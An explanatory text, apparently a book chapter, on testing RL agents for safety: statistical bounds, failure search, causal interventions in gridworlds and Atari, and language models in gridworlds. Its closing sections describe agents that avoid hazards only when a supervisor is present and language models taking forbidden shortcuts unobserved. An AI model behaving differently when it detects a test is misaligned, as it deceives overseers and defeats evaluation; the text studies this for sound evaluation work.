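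The ensemble was more useful as a warning system. Each of the five agents estimates how much reward is still to come. Write $\mu$ for the average of the five estimates and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree. Kenton and colleagues combined the two into a single score,

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights, and used it to predict whether the agent would fall into the lava within a certain number of steps. They tested the predictions on one attempt at each of 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the disagreement improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels, and predictions ten steps ahead were much less accurate overall.

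The warning was meant to let a human take over. But one step before the agent lands in the lava, it is usually already in mid-air, where no human could save it. A useful warning would have to come before the jump, which requires predicting several steps ahead.

Frequent false alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose one step in 1,000 comes just before a fall, and the system detects 90% of falls but gives a false alarm on 5% of the other steps. The human would receive about 55 false alarms for every correct alarm.

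### One patient in training, nine in the test

Kwon and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind on diabetes treatment, with eight constrained algorithms. Their agents recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated patients. The patients fell into nine cohorts, one for each pairing of three age groups with three combinations of diabetes type and treatment. For each cohort, the researchers used each algorithm to train a policy on one patient, then tested that policy on nine others. The patients differed in traits that the agent could not observe, such as how strongly they respond to insulin.

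The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The second is a risk index based on the glucose level $G$:

$$r = 10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\big]^2.$$

The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either end of the target range, which runs from 70 to 180 mg/dL. It reaches 18.5 at 54 mg/dL, which is 16 below the range, and at about 232 mg/dL, which is 52 above it. A fall below the range therefore scores as more dangerous than an equal rise above it.

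| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
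| TRPO-Lag | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirements. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average on the training patients, but none met either requirement on the new patients. The change of patient mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Time in range differed by at most 6.6 percentage points among the seven algorithms on the training patients, but it fell by more than 8 points for each of them on the new patients.

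PCPO is the exception, because it did slightly better on new patients than on its training patients. An evaluator who looked only at the gap between the two groups would rank it best of the eight, although it kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time for both. It never learned to control glucose well, so its safety could not drop much on new patients. The gap is informative only for agents that were safe in training.

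Training on one patient is an extreme case. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data about individual patients are scarce in practice, and argued that this restriction forces the agent to learn general dynamics. The agent could equally learn a policy that suits only that patient, because nothing in training penalises it for doing so. The results do not show how large the gap would be after training on 50 patients.

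It is also unclear how much of the loss was avoidable, because some patients may be harder to treat under any policy. A policy trained directly on each new patient would be a fairer baseline. If that policy also kept glucose in range only 77% of the time, the original policy would have lost nothing by training on someone else. The test episodes also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one day in training. Separating the effect of a new patient from the effect of a longer episode would require comparing the new and training patients over the same number of days.

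### What the shield changed

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to the trained policies. The shield pairs each of the policy's highest-ranked insulin doses with every available meal size. A separate model, which adjusts to each patient using recent readings, predicts how each combination would affect the patient's glucose. The shield then reduces the probability of any combination predicted to take glucose too low or too high.

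The shield increased time in range most for patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump, by 13.54 percentage points for CPO, to 95.05%, and by 14.15 points for PPO-Lag. Among type 2 patients without a pump, it also increased time in range for every algorithm, but it made glucose levels more variable for three of them, which is itself a risk.

The shield did little for PCPO because it can only choose among the policy's candidate actions. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes worked better with such poor policies. With good policies, the simpler shield often did worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large doses of insulin, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which raised it again.

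Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee against low glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ over the period it predicts. If the shield permits only actions with a predicted minimum glucose of at least $70 + \varepsilon$, each permitted action keeps glucose at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They set the threshold at 80, which allows for an error of 10.

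The shield they tested does not meet these conditions, because it makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them, and it stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, where small errors made it overreact. The guarantee therefore does not cover the range in which a patient is closest to danger. The shield also leaves the policy unchanged, so finding out what the policy has learned requires testing it with the shield off.

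### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent episodes without entering a hazard. If its true rate of violation is $p$ per episode, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes 1,000 test episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.3%. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a violation. A single violation would raise the bound to about 0.47%. Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, a fleet of delivery robots making 10,000 trips a day would average 30 violations a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million episodes without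 a violation.

Most of the 1,000 episodes may not have tested the constraint. If the hazard was in the agent's way in only 50 of them, the upper bound based on those 50 successful encounters is 5.8% per encounter, about 20 times the bound calculated from all 1,000 episodes. The per-encounter bound is more useful if the agent will meet hazards more often in deployment. For example, if a hazard will be in the way in half of deployment episodes, and those encounters are like the ones in the test, the bound is about 2.9% per episode.

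The episodes also have to be independent. If the agent and the environment are deterministic, running 20 levels 50 times each produces 1,000 episodes but only 20 separate results, and the bound for new levels drawn in the same way is 14%. Similarly, even if a policy had been safe for all nine new patients in a cohort, the upper bound on the share of patients it would harm would be 28%, however many days the simulation ran.

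The bound holds only for the distribution that the test levels came from. If the route follower completed a million episodes on the original corridor levels without entering a hazard, the bound would be 0.0003%. That would be correct for those levels, but the route follower still enters every hazard in the top row. Running more episodes tightens the bound but doesn't extend it to other distributions. Leike and colleagues point out that a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

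### Searching for failures

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, an evaluator who runs 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Uesato and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random sampling can miss an agent's failures entirely, which can lead developers to deploy an unsafe agent.

Their alternative is to train a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, whether the agent will fail, and then run the agent where the predicted risk is highest. A good agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so the network learns from the agent's training history, which includes the failures of earlier, weaker versions. The search works only if the final agent fails in situations similar to those in which the earlier versions failed.

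The share of failures in such a search is not an estimate of how often the agent fails, because the evaluator has deliberately picked dangerous levels. But the evaluator can correct for this. Let $P(\theta)$ be the probability of level $\theta$ in the distribution of interest, and $Q(\theta)$ its probability in the search. Let $f(\theta)$ be 1 if the agent fails on that level and 0 otherwise. The corrected estimate from $n$ levels is

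$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\theta_i)\,\frac{P(\theta_i)}{Q(\theta_i)}.$$

Suppose the hazard is in the corridor's top row in 1% of levels, and an evaluator who suspects a problem there draws half of 100 test levels from that 1%. The route follower fails on about 50 levels. Each failure is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/100, or 1%, which is the true failure rate. Random sampling would have produced about one failure in 100 episodes, and quite possibly none. But if the evaluator never tests some kind of level, the estimate leaves out every failure there.

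Later methods have mostly improved the prediction. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the whole episode, including the agent's actions, and scores each candidate level by how likely the predicted episode is to end in failure. The researchers tested it on a car-parking agent, a humanoid and a simulated self-driving car. Each method could run the real simulator on 50 levels, and they counted only failures not already in the training log.

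With the best search procedure for each task, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking (compared with 11.2 for the best competing predictor), 21.5 with the humanoid (compared with 17.6) and 12.2 in driving (compared with 6.8). Random sampling found only 0.5 in parking, where failures were rare. DreamTest's advantage over random sampling was smaller in driving, where the final agent left the road on 12.8% of the logged tracks that the researchers re-ran. At that rate, 50 random tracks would contain about six failures.

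Xu and colleagues also found that training logs don't reliably show how the final agent behaves. When they re-ran 4,547 parking levels with the final agent, 71 recorded failures became successes, more than half of the recorded failures, and 20 recorded successes became failures. In driving, 227 failures became successes, but 291 successes became failures. A designer therefore can't assume an agent is still safe on a level where it was safe before, and should test the final version on the old levels as well as new ones.

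The parking results need the same caution as average returns, because an episode counts as a failure if the car hits something or does not park. A car that stops safely in the wrong place would count as much as a collision. To use this kind of search to test safety, the evaluator would have to train the predictor on collisions alone, which are rarer and so provide fewer examples.

Another approach relies on human judgement about which levels are hard. According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026), many search methods treat low reward as a sign that failure is near, which is little help with a well-trained agent. In one common task, balancing a pole on a cart, every successful test earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which tests came close to failure. The paper's method starts with the levels a person would expect to be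 hardest, such as a lunar landing with a high initial speed, and then spreads later tests evenly over the untested possibilities. It needed less than half as much testing as random selection.

Testing the hardest corridor levels first is a good way to find failures of skill, but it would be slow to find the route follower's failures, which occur on easy levels, where the hazard is in the top row and the straight path is clear. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one, so they also spread their tests out.

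A search that finds nothing is difficult to interpret. The formula for a clean record doesn't apply because the levels are not a random sample, and the predictor may be poor. In parking, DreamTest scored 0.12 on a scale where random ranking would score 0.014 and perfect ranking 1. All these methods also search only within the range of levels that somebody has defined. If hazard colour is not one of the settings that the search can change, it will never find the colour avoider's mistake.

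### Guarantees and certificates

Some researchers try to learn more from test episodes than an overall rate. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use sampled episodes to estimate which states are safe for the agent. They first train a network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers, then draw two boundaries among the compressed states. One boundary encloses a cautious estimate of the safe region, and the other encloses a more generous estimate. States between the two may or may not be safe, so the agent gets more training from starting positions that tend to lead to them.

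Each boundary has a bound on the probability that the agent violates the safety constraint. The researchers used 1,000 episodes and set the permitted chance of error to 0.1%. For a simulated four-legged robot, the lower and upper bounds were 11% and 41% after ordinary training, and 9% and 18% after the additional training. The same amount of further ordinary training instead gave bounds of 20% and 45%. For balancing a pole on a cart, the bounds fell from 21% and 48% to 10% and 15%.

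These figures are still far too high for a serious hazard, though the method helps locate the danger. It also assumes that the sampled episodes are representative of deployment, which Prashant and Easwaran call a trivial assumption. In the corridor, that assumption fails when the hazard moves to the top row.

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) address new environments more directly in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. They consider families of tasks that change in regular steps. For example, a car must drive round an obstacle to a goal, and its starting point and goal are one unit further left in each successive task. They train a network on demonstrations of the first few tasks to act as a certificate, a function $C(s,i)$ that assigns a number to each state $s$ in task $i$. Along a successful demonstration, the number must never be negative and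 must fall by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at every step until the car reaches the goal. It must also keep falling from one task to the next, and be negative at every unsafe state.

If a function meets these conditions, all the demonstrations reach their goals safely. The function's value starts at $C(s_0,i)$, falls by more than $\varepsilon$ at each step and cannot go below zero, so the car must reach the goal within about $C(s_0,i)/\varepsilon$ steps. The car cannot pass through an unsafe state on the way because the value would be negative there.

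The theorem covers only the demonstrations, which anyone could confirm are safe by looking at them. To evaluate a new agent, Subramanian and colleagues run it on later tasks in the family and count the states where it breaks the conditions. Agents that broke them less often solved more of the new tasks. The counts could help a designer find where an agent goes wrong, but their link to success is a correlation, not a guarantee. Part of the correlation comes from the counting method, which treats every step after a collision as a violation, so an agent that crashes early will have a high violation rate for that reason alone.

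The tasks with obstacles were much harder for the agents than the same tasks without them, and even algorithms designed to generalise did badly. But the obstacle stayed in the same place within each family of tasks, because all tasks in a family have the same unsafe states by definition. An agent that had learned only to avoid that one place could pass every task without being able to recognise an obstacle anywhere else.

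## Changing one feature of the environment at a time

If an obstacle never moves, testing on more levels cannot distinguish an agent that avoids the obstacle from one that avoids its location. The tester has to change one feature and hold the other fixed, which researchers call an intervention.

### Seeing a feature and setting it

A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because low air pressure causes both. Turning the needle down by hand doesn't change the probability of a storm. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low})$ is the probability of a storm when the needle happens to be low, and $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low}))$ is the probability when somebody has set it low.

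$P(\text{action} \mid \text{feature})$ is how often an agent takes an action on levels where a feature happens to be present. $P(\text{action} \mid do(\text{feature}))$ is how often it takes that action when a tester has put the feature there, whatever else the level contains. The two can differ if a confounder, another feature that tends to appear with the first, also affects what the agent does.

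The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* compares a proper intervention to surgery because it can affect the outcome only through the feature it changes. Giving patients a useless drug fails this test if being treated helps them recover. In the corridor, an editing tool that moved the hazard but also brightened the picture would fail too, because the agent might react to the brightness. The tester's choice also must not depend on anything else that affects the agent, which is a good reason to choose at random which levels to alter.

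### Grass and sand

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment on this difference. An agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right. A pill at one end gives a reward, and reaching either end finishes the episode. The floor is grass or sand.

Agent A trained only on mazes where sand appeared with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations. For the test, the researchers drew one of agent A's two kinds of maze at random, then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other side. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

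| Probability of | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Going left when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Going right when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Going left when the researchers set the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Going right when the researchers set the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Left alone, both agents almost always reach the pill. Once the researchers control its position, agent A finds it only about half the time. When they set the floor instead, agent A went to the side that matched the floor with probabilities of 0.996 and 0.987, while agent B's figures were 0.515 and 0.497. (The paper's text pairs sand with the left and its table of results pairs grass with the left, so one of them has the labels swapped.)

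The calculation shows where the two kinds of probability part. Let $L_{\text{sand}}$ be the probability that the agent goes left on sand when the pill is on the left, and $L_{\text{grass}}$ the same probability on grass. For an agent that the researchers only watch,

$$P(\text{goes left} \mid \text{pill left}) = L_{\text{sand}}\,P(\text{sand} \mid \text{pill left}) + L_{\text{grass}}\,P(\text{grass} \mid \text{pill left}).$$

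When they set the pill's position, the adjustment formula applies:

$$P(\text{goes left} \mid do(\text{pill left})) = L_{\text{sand}}\,P(\text{sand}) + L_{\text{grass}}\,P(\text{grass}).$$

The observational and adjustment formulas differ only in how they weight the two floors. In the unaltered mazes, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so the observational formula gives sand all the weight. The adjustment formula treats the pill's position as set independently of the floor, so it weights each floor by its overall share, about one half. An agent that goes left on sand and right on grass, wherever the pill is, scores 1 by the observational formula and about ½ by the adjustment formula. An agent that follows the pill scores 1 by both.

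The adjustment formula also requires the agent's behaviour on grass with the pill on the left. The unaltered environment never produces this maze, so the researchers had to build it to measure that behaviour.

Moving the pill from right to left raised agent A's probability of going left by only 0.009, from 0.527 (1 − 0.473) to 0.536, compared with an increase of 0.992 for agent B. Agent A's 0.536 should therefore not be read as a slight preference for the pill. It may exceed one half only because one floor appeared a little more often.

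The 0.996 also depends on the flat prior that Déletang and colleagues used for each estimate. This prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real runs, so 250 successes in 250 runs would give 251/252, or 0.996. A single failure in 250 runs would lower the estimate only to 0.992. For a serious hazard, a tester should therefore report the raw counts with a margin of error. Déletang and colleagues give no margins of error and acknowledge that leaving them out could lead an analyst to underestimate the probability of failure.

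### Replaying, pushing and opening doors

In Déletang and colleagues' method, an analyst first tries the trained agent in various environments to see what might matter. The analyst then writes down a causal model, which states which features could affect which others, and estimates its probabilities from simulated runs. The analyst can use the model to answer questions about interventions and check the answers with further runs. Déletang and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of whether an agent avoids lava. None of their six experiments tests this, but several also apply to hazards.

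Their simulator can replay an episode exactly up to a chosen step, change one thing and continue. In the corridor, a tester could replay the first four steps of the detour, which take the agent two cells along the top row, and then move the hazard from the middle row to a cell ahead of the agent. The agent would get a total of 36 if it turned back and took the middle row, and 10 if it walked on through the hazard. An agent that looks for hazards only at the start would walk through it.

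In another experiment, the floor at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the end. An agent without memory still chose correctly at least 97.7% of the time. It immediately moved to one side of the corridor and stayed there, so its position recorded the cue. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite side partway along, its success rate fell to 10.7% for one cue and 0.4% for the other. An agent with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time. A corridor agent's safety could likewise depend on its position, and pushing it a cell or two would reveal that.

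The closest parallel to a safety precaution is an experiment in which the agent needs a key only if a door is closed. One agent trained with both open and closed doors, and another with only closed doors. Both nearly always reached the reward behind the door. When the researchers closed the door, both agents picked up the key with probability 0.998. When the door was open, the agent trained only on closed doors still picked up the key with probability 0.996, compared with 0.513 for the other. The agent trained only on closed doors therefore took the precaution whether or not it was needed. Even the agent that had trained with open doors took a useless key about half the time, so the results of such tests may not be clean.

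The result also depends on where the tester moves an object. An agent trained with a reward in the southern quarter of a room collected it there 98.6% of the time, but only 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. A tester who moved the reward only to the west would have greatly overestimated how well the agent adapted to new locations.

### Four tests in the corridor

The table lists four changes to the corridor that test the main alternatives to the hazard avoider. Each row starts from a training level, where the direct path brings a reward of 14 and the detour brings 40.

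| Change | Direct path | Detour | Rival exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hazard to the top row | 44 | 10 | Route follower takes the detour and enters the hazard |
| Remove the hazard | 44 | 40 | Route follower still takes the detour |
| Make the hazard blue | 14 | 40 | Colour avoider takes the direct path |
| Lengthen the detour to 40 steps | 14 | 10 | Price payer takes the direct path |

**Moving the hazard.** An agent that switches to the middle row is not the route follower. But moving the hazard makes two changes, since it clears the middle row and blocks the top one. An agent could therefore score 44 here by checking only the middle row and taking the top row whenever the middle is blocked. To detect such an agent, the designer can open a bottom row that mirrors the top one, then run the agent with a hazard in the middle row only, and again with a second hazard in the top row.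 An agent that takes the top row in the first run should switch to the bottom row in the second, where the bottom route scores 40 and the top route 10.

An agent that has only learned to avoid red passes this test because the hazard is still red. An agent that enters the hazard whenever the shortcut is worth the penalty also passes, because the direct path is now both safe and short.

**Removing the hazard.** This test puts nothing at risk, so it also suits a real robot. An agent that switches to the direct path was taking the detour because of something about the hazard, but the test doesn't show whether it was responding to the danger or the colour. An agent that keeps taking the detour may be the route follower, or it may be a hazard avoider that has never seen an empty grid or that misjudges a difference of only 4 points.

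Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran tests like this on Atari video games. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. Six kinds of agent had typical scores of 6,244 to 14,269 in the ordinary game. When the researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts, none of the six had a typical score above 81, although human players improved.

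The agents had clearly not learned to rescue the joey whatever the circumstances. It is less clear whether they had learned to avoid danger, because punching monkeys also earns points, and the researchers say that agents put this ahead of the rescue. Removing the monkeys took away both a hazard and a source of reward. A cleaner test would have made the monkeys harmless but still worth points when punched.

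How testers remove a feature from the environment can matter as much as the fact that they remove it. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, an agent called MDQN scored 34 in the ordinary game and 0.38 when all the cars stood still. It scored 40 in a variant that stopped the cars at the edge.

**Changing the hazard's appearance.** The hazard is now blue instead of red, but it still deducts 30 points and is still marked with a cross, so the agent can recognise it. An agent that takes the detour doesn't depend on red, and one that walks into the hazard may have learned only to avoid red.

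An unfamiliar colour could also disturb the agent's behaviour in general. In Blüml and colleagues' boxing game, turning the player's own figure red cut the scores of all six kinds of agent from between 77 and 99 to just below zero. A blue mark on a wall, away from both routes, is a useful control in the corridor. If the mark also disrupts the agent's behaviour, the problem is not specific to blue hazards.

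Turning all the cars black in the Atari game Freeway lowered one agent's score from 27 to 10 and another's from 32 to 18. The score counts crossings, so the agents could have lost points either by failing to recognise the repainted cars as hazards or by hesitating at the kerb. Counting collisions would distinguish between these explanations.

**Lengthening the detour.** The last test checks whether an agent will violate the constraint for more reward. If the top row is 17 rows above the middle one, the detour takes 17 + 6 + 17 = 40 steps and scores 10, while crossing the hazard scores 14. An agent that weighs the hazard penalty against other rewards crosses, while one that has learned to avoid the hazard takes the detour despite the lower score. An agent that always heads for the top row also takes the detour, so this test cannot replace the first two.

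Making the grid taller lengthens the detour, but it also changes how the grid looks and makes the episode longer, and an agent that has never walked 40 steps may fail to find the way. The designer should therefore also test the agent on the same grid with an ordinary wall in place of the hazard. If the agent takes the detour around the wall but crosses the hazard, it is able to take the detour but doesn't take it when the hazard is there.

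Testing detours of several lengths gives an estimate of the penalty the agent has learned. An agent that has learned a penalty of $p$ and doesn't discount later rewards switches to crossing once the detour is longer than $p + 6$ steps, so a switch between 34 and 38 steps suggests a penalty of about 30. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and the hazard in the middle cell, an agent with a penalty of 30 would already cross at 30 steps, and the formula above would give a penalty of 22 to 24.

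Very long detours don't work for measuring larger values of $p$, the penalty the agent assigns to crossing the hazard, because beyond 50 steps the whole trip loses points and an agent might prefer to give up. A bonus placed past the hazard works better, since the agent should cross once the bonus exceeds $p - 4$. If it refuses a bonus of 100, $p$ is at least 104.

### Checking the test itself

Some interventions have no effect. For example, lowering the hazard penalty from 30 to 3 during a test won't change the behaviour of a trained agent that receives no information about the penalty and is no longer learning. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes a subtler case in Amidar, a maze game in which the player must avoid enemies. Placing an enemy just round a corner would not show whether an agent had learned to avoid enemies, because their positions come from a fixed timetable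 and the displaced enemy jumps back to its scheduled place at the next step. To make the test informative, the researchers had to replace the timetable with rules, such as chasing the player on sight.

Other interventions change too much. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call these "fat-hand" interventions, such as teleporting the agent to a new position. They also distinguish between editing the picture and editing the game's state. Blurring part of the picture can produce an image that the game could never display, and a network's response to such an image may be a poor guide to its behaviour in play. Changing the game's state and letting the game draw the picture avoids this. They also warn against repeated interventions on agents with memory, so it's safer to start each run from a fresh copy.

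Even a plausible-looking game screen can be too unfamiliar for an agent. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, filled in one line segment of the Amidar board before the game began. Although this left the agent with less to do, its reward fell by a factor of about ten. In the worst of their tests, agents mostly stood still. Standing still on an altered level is evidence of confusion, so a tester should not count it as either avoiding or violating the constraint.

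Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on each kind of altered level, to find out how well an agent could do on it. This is a good control when the original agent may be unable to recognise a hazard. If a new agent with the same inputs learns to avoid the blue hazard, those inputs contain the information needed to avoid it. A poor result is harder to interpret, because training can fail. The agent they trained on boards with some enemies removed earned only 14% of the baseline agent's reward, although fewer enemies should have made the game easier.

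As a control, Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 volunteers practise an ordinary game and then play an altered version. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the agents' losses in those games. But people bring a lifetime of knowledge to a game, and a change that is trivial for them may hide information that the agent had no reason to learn.

### When the confounding feature is unknown

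Somebody has to think of colour or price before testing it, but moving the hazard doesn't require guessing which feature the agent relies on. In the grass and sand experiment, switching the pill was enough to expose agent A, even if nobody had noticed the floor. Randomising the hazard's position breaks its link with every feature that doesn't move with it, including ones the designer never listed.

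A failure then shows that something other than the hazard guides the agent, but identifying it can be much harder. In Déletang and colleagues' case it was the floor, which they could see, but they don't expect the cause to be so visible in general. One way to find it is to take a level where the agent is safe and one where it fails, and copy half of the differences from one to the other. If 16 features differ and one is responsible, four rounds of halving will find it.

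Testing every combination of the suspected features is more thorough. Brown and Young paired each of four colours with each of six shapes equally often. Averaging an agent's scores over all objects of one colour then showed how much it valued that colour, separately from the effect of shape. In the corridor, two hazard rows, two colours, two detour lengths and two states of the camera light would make 16 levels.

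The agent's behaviour can also suggest features to test that a researcher might not think of. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score displayed in Amidar seemed to influence their agent as much as its own position did. The display has no effect on the game, but resetting it at intervals or filling it with random numbers made the agent do worse, typically because an enemy caught it sooner.

Such clues need an intervention to confirm them. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to use the paddle to work out where the ball is. Yet maps of which pixels influence an agent look as one would hope, highlighting the ball and both paddles. When Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent while the ball was coming towards the agent, one agent's typical score fell from 19 to −15.

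A tester who doesn't know which feature to change can use a search to choose the levels. The training methods in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the tester could examine what those levels have in common. This would expose an agent that had only learned a fixed route, but not one that enters hazards whenever the reward outweighs the penalty, because that agent still gets the best possible return. The search should therefore also look for levels where the agent enters hazards.

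### What single changes leave untested

An agent can pass every test that changes one feature and still fail when two change together. Suppose it avoids anything that is either red or in the middle row. It avoids a blue hazard in the middle row and a red one in the top row, but walks into a blue hazard in the top row. With ten features that each have two settings, changing one at a time takes 11 levels, including the original. Adding every pair brings the total to 56, and testing every combination takes 1,024. Testing every pair is usually practical in a simulator, but testing larger combinations soon becomes impractical.

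The background matters for the same reason. If the camera light were on in all four corridor tests, the agent that is careful only under supervision would pass them all. The agent that mistakes hazards for walls would also pass them all, whether the light was on or off.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that performs close to optimally across a large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Four levels are nowhere near such a set. Even a perfect causal model would not show that the agent had learned a constraint, because an agent that treats the hazard as just another penalty could have the same model. It would know exactly what the hazard does and cross it whenever the detour would reduce its reward more.

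## Agents that can tell whether they are being tested

An agent that avoids hazards only while the camera light is on will pass every test run with the light on. In the corridor, the designer can expose this supervised avoider by switching the light off. A language model is harder to check because a test can differ from ordinary use in many small ways, and the designer may not know which of these differences the model detects.

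### The absent supervisor

In a gridworld from Leike and colleagues, the agent can see whether a supervisor is present. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on a yellow tile on the short path, but only when the supervisor is there. The hidden performance measure deducts the points every time. Both algorithms they tried learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

The corridor has the same values for the goal, each step and the hazard, so it gives a rough idea of the scores. Suppose the hazard penalty applies only when the camera light is on, which happens in half of the episodes. The hidden average in the table includes the penalty whether or not the light is on.

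| Agent | Visible reward, light on | Visible reward, light off | Visible average | Hidden average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoider | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Supervised avoider | 40 | 44 | 42 | 27 |
| Agent that always crosses | 14 | 44 | 29 | 14 |

The supervised avoider earns the most visible reward, so a training method that worked perfectly would produce it. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent usually gains reward by overcoming a robustness problem but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. Here the hazard avoider loses an average of 2 points per episode because it still avoids the hazard when the light is off.

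"AI Safety Gridworlds" accepts that it can seem unfair to judge an agent by a performance measure it never observes. It compares the agent's behavior to the scandal over diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. Engineers programmed the cars to do that, whereas the gridworld agent learned it from the rewards during ordinary training.

Leike and colleagues suggest penalising an agent in training for the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence, which is how much can be learned about one by observing the other. A tester could also measure this quantity. In the corridor, it is one bit for the supervised avoider, because the light completely determines its route. It is zero for both the hazard avoider and the agent that always crosses, so a tester would still need to count hazard entries to distinguish them.

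### What a pass is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is a supervised avoider and a 90% chance that it is a hazard avoider. Bayes' rule gives the odds after $n$ passes:

$$\frac{P(\text{supervised avoider} \mid n \text{ passes})}{P(\text{hazard avoider} \mid n \text{ passes})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \left(\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{supervised avoider})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hazard avoider})}\right)^{n}.$$

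If the light is on in every trial, both agents always pass, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the probability of a supervised avoider is still 10% after 1,000 passes. The passes do show that the agent's violation rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for episodes with the light on.

Now suppose the evaluator runs ten trials, and a supervised avoider would have a 50% chance of failing each one, perhaps because the light is randomly off half the time. Ten passes would then divide the odds by 1,024, and the probability would fall to about 0.01%.

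An evaluator can rarely remove every sign of a test from a language model's environment. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent recognises a trial as a test. If the agent always behaves safely in trials it recognises and fails half the time in the others, it passes a trial with probability $1 - (1-r)/2$. With $r = 0.9$, that is 0.95, and ten passes lower the 10% prior only to 6%. It would take about 135 passes to match the ten in the previous example, or about 1,400 with $r = 0.99$, and no number would be enough if the agent recognised every trial.

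This calculation assumes that recognition is independent from one trial to the next. If the same giveaway appears in all 135 trials, an agent that notices it once will probably notice it every time, and the trials together provide little more evidence than a single trial.

### Language models in the same gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned Leike and colleagues' gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. They first ran four models without further training. In the absent supervisor world, all four preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged a visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4.

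The prompts contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. They did not state that the tile was forbidden or explain what the supervisor was for, so the crossings show that the models did not infer a constraint from the grid. The test did not measure whether they would break a constraint stated in the prompt.

Çağatan and Zhao withheld the objective because descriptions of these gridworlds have been public since 2017, and a model that recognised one might imitate the safe behaviour it had read about. To check how much the missing objective mattered, they told one model in the boat race world to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, but another model reached 48.4 without that instruction. They conclude that the prompts are not the main problem. However, the boat race has no forbidden tile, so a similar check in the absent supervisor world would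 be useful.

The gap between visible and hidden reward equals 30 points times the share of episodes in which the model crosses the tile unsupervised. It is therefore about 15 both for an agent that always crosses and for one that crosses only when unsupervised, as in the table above, so it can't be used to tell whether a model responds to the supervisor. The four models had gaps between 13.5 and 17.1. Visible reward does differ between the two kinds of agent, and GPT-5-mini's scores are close to those of the corridor agent that always crosses.

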